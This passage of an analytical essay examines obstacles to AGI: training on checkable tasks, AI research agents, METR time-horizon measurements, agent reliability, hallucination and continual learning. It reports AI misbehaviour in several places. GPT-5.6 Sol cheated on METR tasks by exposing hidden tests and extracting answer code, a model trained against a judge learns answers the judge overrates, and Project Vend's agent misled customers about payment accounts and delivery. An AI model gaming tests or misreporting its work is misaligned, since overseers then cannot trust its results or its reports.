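a year. Getting the same 12-fold gain from algorithms alone would take about 2.3 years. With the sixfold estimate, the usual gain is 24-fold, and algorithms alone would need about 1.8 years to match it. On these figures, a complete halt in compute growth would roughly halve the speed of progress.

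The slowdown could be worse, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. If they had to test ideas only on small models, they might miss the ones that work at large scale.

Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress can also speed up without faster growth in training compute. METR studied the company from August to October 2026. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. That help also needs chips, so a laboratory short of compute may have to choose between training its next model and running the agents that help design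 it.

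## Tasks whose results are hard to check, including original research

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is fairly clear what counts as a good result. The results of much cognitive work are harder to judge. For example, a manager who reorganises a department may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Reinforcement learning may therefore leave AI far better at code and mathematics than at work that nobody can score.

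### How training on checkable tasks works

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better programs. The model receives a task, such as sorting a list of dates, and writes eight programs for it. A checker runs each program against a set of tests and awards 1 point if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. If two of the eight pass, the average score is 0.25. The training program compares each attempt with that average:

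passing attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

failing attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

It then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers, and moves on to another task. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one such method, group relative policy optimization, to train its R1 reasoning model.

If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore needs tasks that the model can do only some of the time. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, notes that automatic scores are often less noisy than human opinions, but high scores may be rare.

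The survey adds that such scores usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A program can pass every test and still be too tangled for any other engineer to maintain.

### A program and a business strategy

Suppose the task is to write a strategy for a chain of bakeries, and the score is whether the chain makes a profit over the next three years.

The delay alone makes training impractical. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model through 60 rounds of attempts and adjustments in about three hours. If each round took three years, the same training would take 180 years. Running thousands of bakeries at once would not help much, because each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

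The results would also be ambiguous. Suppose a good strategy has a 60% chance of making a profit and a mediocre one has a 50% chance, and two similar chains try one each. Half the time both chains succeed or both fail, 30% of the time the good strategy does better, and 20% of the time the mediocre one does. Telling the two apart with the usual statistical confidence would take nearly 400 chains per strategy. Even then, the profit would be a single score for hundreds of decisions. A simulated market would be much faster, but the model would learn whatever worked in the simulation.

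For some tasks, it never becomes clear how good the result is. If a company wants a new logo, designers may disagree about which candidate is best, and no later event will settle who was right.

### The argument that this blocks AGI

The argument has four premises:

1. Most cognitive work includes tasks whose results no computer can check cheaply.
2. Models now become expert at a task mainly through reinforcement learning with reliable scores.
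3. What they learn from checkable tasks does not carry over well enough to other tasks.
4. Developers have no adequate substitute for an automatic check.

If all four are true, more training of the present kind will produce models that are brilliant programmers but mediocre managers. A lot of work is clearly difficult to check, though many jobs have checkable parts, such as whether an accountant's totals agree. The claim about expertise is less certain, because pretraining already makes models quite good at writing and advising. AISI says that models lag on hard-to-verify tasks, which is a much weaker claim than saying they can't do them.

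One option for developers is to score work against written criteria. A grader may not know whether a bakery's strategy will succeed, but can check whether it includes the cost of ovens or considers what happens if a rival cuts prices. This should work best where experts agree on what good work contains. But a plan can meet every criterion and still be bad, and training will favour such plans if they score well.

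Another approach is to have an AI system judge the results. Developers already do this with reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. A reward model can score a million answers, and recognising good work is often easier than producing it. But a judge trained on people's opinions can reward a plan's long-run success only as far as those people could foresee it. A model trained using the judge's scores may also learn to produce answers that the judge overrates.

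The remaining reply is that skills do transfer. Yin and colleagues tested this by varying the training tasks and the scoring method separately. They trained versions of a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using competition mathematics for some and open-ended chat requests for others. They scored responses with either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model without access to the correct answer.

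| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on automatically checked mathematics greatly improved chat, so some transfer occurs, but the improvement then levelled off. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on chat with a reward model produced a score twice as high. On mathematics, it nearly matched training with the automatic check, except on the hardest competition problems.

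These results are evidence against the premise that nothing can replace an automatic check, at least for chat, but they are weaker evidence about business strategy. An AI judge graded the chat tests, and the model had been trained to score well with a different AI, so its results may partly reflect preferences that the two AIs share. Part of the early gain may also have come from the model learning to answer like an assistant, which a raw pretrained model does badly.

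### Does the training add abilities?

In 2025 researchers began to argue over whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training and counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's attempts was correct.

The number of attempts matters. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. Training raises its chance to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other.

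| | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 92% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

In mathematics, code and questions about images, Yue and colleagues found that the trained model solved many more problems than the untrained one when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had 128. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems before training than after it. On another test, the untrained model made at least one attempt with sound reasoning on 24 of the 25 hardest questions it solved, so lucky guesses did not explain the result. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing abilities more reliable but added none. Training on the written reasoning of a stronger model did add abilities, but that requires a stronger model.

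Later work has challenged this conclusion without settling the matter. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead with any number of attempts up to 32, but in the 2025 experiments the untrained models sometimes caught up only after a hundred attempts or more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier tasks to harder ones. Starting with easier tasks could help because a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails.

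If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining limits what a model can do, so a shortage of pretraining data becomes more serious. For tasks whose results can be checked, greater reliability may be enough in practice. An engineer can ask for 128 programs, run the tests and keep one that works. But a bakery chain cannot tell which of 128 strategies is good, so a model that produces a good one once in 128 attempts is of little use to it.

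### Original research

Research combines most of these difficulties. Nobody has the answer in advance, a result's importance may take years to become clear, and researchers disagree about which questions are interesting.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments. It could not look up the answers because they were not yet online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

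They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. After a few methods failed, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called that "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

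The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that used the conference's own review form. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The reviewer's performance is mildly encouraging for AI judges, because a judge with better taste than the writer could supply the missing score for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Adding some good papers by people would be an easy way to test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

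Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. To test whether the scaffolding had caused the failures, they repeated one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own software, and most of the same failures occurred. Stronger models have since appeared, so the result is best read as a baseline for mid-2026. Sceptics also have reason for caution, because nine of eleven collaborators wrongly expected before the runs that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

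### Mathematics, where proofs can be checked

AI has done much better at original mathematics, where a computer can check proofs written in Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats work on the unit distance problem, a geometry question, as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions, but a single success does not show how often AI succeeds.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can solve open mathematical problems. Bloom, who maintains a website that tracks the conjectures of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two problems (3%). By 29 October, about two months after the launch, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. That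 count isn't a score for AI, because it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but it suggests that many of the problems were within reach of someone with more time or money.

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about those without Lean proofs.

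Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's release of AI-written math papers how often the model succeeded. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

Even when Lean verifies a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A valid proof also may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions already in the literature. It can be even harder to establish who deserves credit. In September 2026, OpenAI's model produced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem,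 a famous question about fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

AI-generated proofs can also be hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a colleague of one mathematician recalls him saying that a paper on one of his favourite problems was unintelligible and that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Others were more impressed, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who called the release the start of a new era. A model can evidently become very good at finding proofs while remaining poor at explaining them, as one would expect if its training rewarded only correct proofs.

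### AI that does AI research

This obstacle matters more than most because AI that could do AI research might remove the others. It might find ways for models to learn from less data or to keep learning after release.

Developers publish several measures of their progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. The company reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and surveyed staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows AI spending for the median OpenAI researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

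None of these figures measures research progress directly. Extra lines of code may be worth little, people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and spending shows only that researchers use the agents. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic also cites a rising success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions, but that rate depends on another AI model's classification of which sessions succeeded.

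Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such help would make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in chips or staff. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. If a one-point gain makes research more productive, the extra research improves algorithms, and better algorithms add further points. Progress speeds up by itself if one point leads to more than one further point.

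They estimate that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so a 1% increase in research yields about a 1% gain in efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. One point therefore has to raise research productivity by about

1 / 0.065 ≈ 15%

For the actual figure, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, and

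4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point. At that rate one point leads to about 0.6 of another, and the effect fades. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is probably an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4%.

The threshold is just as uncertain. In one estimate the paper cites, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the reported 9%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

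Even a real acceleration might be confined to work whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A narrow acceleration could also stall. If training a model costs $100 million, split equally between a process that AI can optimise and one that it can't, making the first process ten times cheaper cuts the total to $55 million. Even making it free would only halve the total.

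Some evidence suggests that the easy gains run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. People had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed it up further. The task is scored automatically, yet the agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

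But narrow research could produce a broadly useful result. An agent trying only to raise a test score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and people could then use that method for work that has no automatic score.

### Signs of progress

Acceptance by human reviewers is weak evidence that an AI system can do original research. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

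Prizes awarded by a jury have the same weakness. If each of 200 AI-written essays has a 1% chance of winning some competition, the chance of at least one win is 87%. A win is good evidence only if the developer announces its entries beforehand.

The share of AI-generated hypotheses that experiments confirm takes failures into account, but a system can raise it by proposing things that everybody already expects. Researchers could correct for this by asking experts beforehand how likely each hypothesis is to be true and giving more weight to those they consider less likely.

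The most direct sign would be a narrowing gap between performance on checkable tasks and on other tasks, unless it narrowed only because the checkable tests were saturated. If the gap closed while developers trained only on checkable tasks, skills would be transferring and the lack of automatic checks would not be binding. If better judges closed the gap and the same money spent on chips did not, the lack of good scores would have been holding progress back. In a small example of the second case, Yin and colleagues found that their models' gains in mathematics were largely complete after 1,000 prompts, but chat kept improving as they added more prompts scored by a reward model. Nobody has yet shown the same for business strategy or research.

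## Long tasks and reliability

A long task gives an AI agent many chances to go wrong, even when a computer can check the final result. An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps may look dependable for ten minutes and still be useless on a month-long project.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task with a probability of

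0.99^100 ≈ 37%

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does much better:

0.999^100 ≈ 90%

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing one of 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

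People often make mistakes and still finish long projects, because they notice most of their mistakes. If the 99% agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and its chance of finishing also rises to 90%. But some errors are much easier to notice than others. A program crash is obvious, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet produces no warning, and every later step may rely on it. An agent also can't undo some errors after noticing them, such as sending a customer the wrong email.

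METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed models' success at longer tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

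### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks without a usable human time.

An agent then attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a technical note, which simplifies to

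success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person. The fitting program chooses h and β to match the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The curve then predicts 70% success on three-hour tasks, 60% on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

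A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

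*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the first three figures in the table, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both figures for GPT-5. The figures for the other 2025 models also come from METR's original set of tasks. On the larger set that METR introduced in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon is about three hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
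|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h |
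| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 h to over 270 h | – |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

The overall trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

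Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 was probably in the easier range. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours took only 14 months, even though it was in the range where difficulty rises steadily.

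### Whether errors come at a constant rate

Toby Ord, who also wrote about the cost of running models, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance. If half of the attempts survive to h, a quarter survive to twice h:

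success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because (1/2)^0.32 is 0.80. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes, that gives

0.32 × 289 minutes ≈ 93 minutes

METR measured 27. The old fitting mistake explains some of the difference, but even after the correction, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is only a tenth as long as its 50% horizon. These agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and less often on long ones. At twice the 50% horizon, his curve predicts 25% success, while METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts 40%.

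One likely reason is that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A mixture like that is enough to produce the mismatch. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every 40 hours of task length on half of all tasks, and with every hour on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then just under four hours and its 80% horizon about 43 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Errors still arrive at a constant rate within each kind of task, as Ord supposed. The mismatch is therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't settle whether errors arrive at a constant rate within each task.

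Measurement problems also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the few that Opus 4.6 fails make the fitted slope shallower. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Errors in the human completion times also widen the gap, by lowering the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raising the 50% horizon.

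A 50% horizon is a poor guide to how an agent will perform when mistakes have serious consequences. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, while a METR-style curve through the two measured horizons puts it at about seven seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

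### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but in its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

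The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was already fragile, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. It fell to about 7 hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks, almost entirely because of a few machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffolding. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

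The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the resulting interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

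The lowest figure is probably the most useful to an employer, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't done it, and someone then has to check the rest of its work. METR thinks the instructions in its prompts can affect how often models cheat, so part of the problem may be easy to fix.

In November 2026 METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

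### Test scores and usable work

METR's main set consists of self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are very different from ordinary work. None involves another agent to negotiate with or compete against, and very few penalize a mistake. METR acknowledges these differences and found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR has measured how often code that passes its tests is also fit to use. In a study from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to use without changes. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions that somewhat newer models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test.

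OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimates how often agents completed tasks in the company's own research work without human intervention.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

That is rapid progress, but METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts success rates of about 70% and 60% for tasks of these lengths. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

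In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because the two sets of figures measure task length by different people's working time. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's professionals were new to theirs, and Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the estimates based on METR's trend would still be three or four times longer than the horizons on real tasks.

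The value of an unreliable agent depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a firm has ten tasks that would each take its staff four hours, and an agent does half of them correctly. If checking takes 20 minutes per task, the staff spend 3.3 hours on checks and 20 hours redoing the failures, which saves about 17 of the original 40 hours. If checking takes two hours per task, they save nothing.

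### A shop and a village of agents

Some developers have tried agents on work where customers argue and there is no prewritten test. In Project Vend, the unprofitable trial that AISI cited, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small vending-machine shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it claimed that it would deliver orders in person.

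None of these tasks was hard by itself. Claude could easily have worked out that selling a cube below cost loses money. The difficulty was getting such decisions right every time, for weeks, with customers who enjoyed finding its weaknesses.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and gave them better tools and stricter procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare. But the agent still considered an onion contract that would have broken an American law against trading onion futures, and offered a security job at less than the minimum wage. When Andon Labs set up a similar shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000. Making a profit among mostly friendly colleagues is therefore weak evidence that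 an agent will be reliable elsewhere.

In AI Village, AISI's other example, the non-profit Sage gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a goal. In the first round, in spring 2025, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month, with some help from viewers. Later rounds used stronger models but could still go badly wrong. In late 2025 agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists, but most never arrived and many contained factual errors. That Christmas, agents told to perform acts of kindness sent unwanted thank-you messages to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, who was furious. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. An agent can carry out every step of such a plan correctly and still do something a sensible person would have stopped to question.

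### Confident false answers

An agent that knows when it is unsure can check the doubtful steps or ask for help. When it hallucinates, it states something false with confidence, so it has no cue to do either. Researchers usually measure hallucinations by asking factual questions and sorting the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short questions with one right answer each.

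| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rankings help cause the problem. Errors arise in pretraining because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from general patterns. If the date appears only once in the training text, the model will often get it wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who want high scores end up training models to guess.

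Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a model that is right with probability p scores on average

p − 3 × (1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's probability of being right, p, is more than 75%, so the model does better to stay silent when it is less sure than that. It still needs a good estimate of p, and a developer that adopts the rule when others don't may fall in the usual rankings.

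False answers were still common on hard questions at the end of 2025. On AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly, among the best scores at the time. But it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the rest, or about 41% of all questions. Published "hallucination rates" can mean either figure, so it helps to check which one a company is using. Both figures overstate the errors in everyday use, because the test's questions are deliberately difficult.

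### Signs that reliability is binding

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability at all. The 80% horizon partly addresses this objection. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends, so with a tenfold gap between them and one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 13 months after the 50% horizon does. Reliability would look like a binding obstacle if the 50% horizon kept rising while the 80% horizon, or a future 95% one, stalled.

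On real work, OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success on tasks of two to four hours between March and October. Yet Naam finds that the company's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That finding covers one company over four months, and his figures include an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so it is too early to call this a stall.

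Rescue rates, which measure how often a person has to step in, are useful only if the reason for each rescue is recorded. A researcher may rescue an agent because it overwrote a file or because the original request made no sense, and only the first is a failure of reliability. A laboratory could test whether reliability is the obstacle by having a person correct an agent's slips without offering any ideas. If the agent then finished many more month-long projects, poor reliability would have been holding it back. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would probably not have gained much from this help, since they did the engineering unaided and failed by settling on weak ideas too early.

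If errors pile up at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would then become

0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 21%

on tasks twice as long, but the agents managed 35%. In March the same calculation gives 5%, against an actual 13%. Failures do grow with length, then, but more slowly than simple accumulation predicts, and the kind of work makes a bigger difference. OpenAI's long tasks may also differ in kind from its short ones. A cleaner test would keep the work the same and vary only its length, for example by having agents convert a small, a medium and a very large program to a new language.

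## Learning on the job

An AI agent could finish a month-long project without a mistake and still start the next one with nothing learned from the first. People usually learn as they work. By the sixth month, a new claims assistant at an insurance office knows that the largest client wants a phone call before any letter, that one roofer's estimates run high, and which claims the manager will want to see. If the office uses an AI assistant instead, it may be no better at the job after six months, even if the staff correct it twenty times a day.

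### What counts as continual learning

The assistant's improvement counts as continual learning only if it lasts and doesn't weaken earlier skills. Corrections in the context window help only until the session ends. A saved note such as "phone the largest client first" lasts longer, but it helps only if the software finds it at the right moment. When the developer retrains the model, the new version may contain nothing from this office.

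*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses the term more broadly, to cover any automatic adaptation after release, whether in the context window, an external store or the weights. It excludes new versions from the developer, which are deliberate, one-off changes.

For AGI, the result of learning matters more than the mechanism. If an assistant with fixed weights became as good as an experienced colleague by its sixth month through notes alone, that would be continual learning. Many current systems fall well short of this. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that accumulate logs and documents but are often no better on day 500 than on day one.

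### Why new training damages old skills

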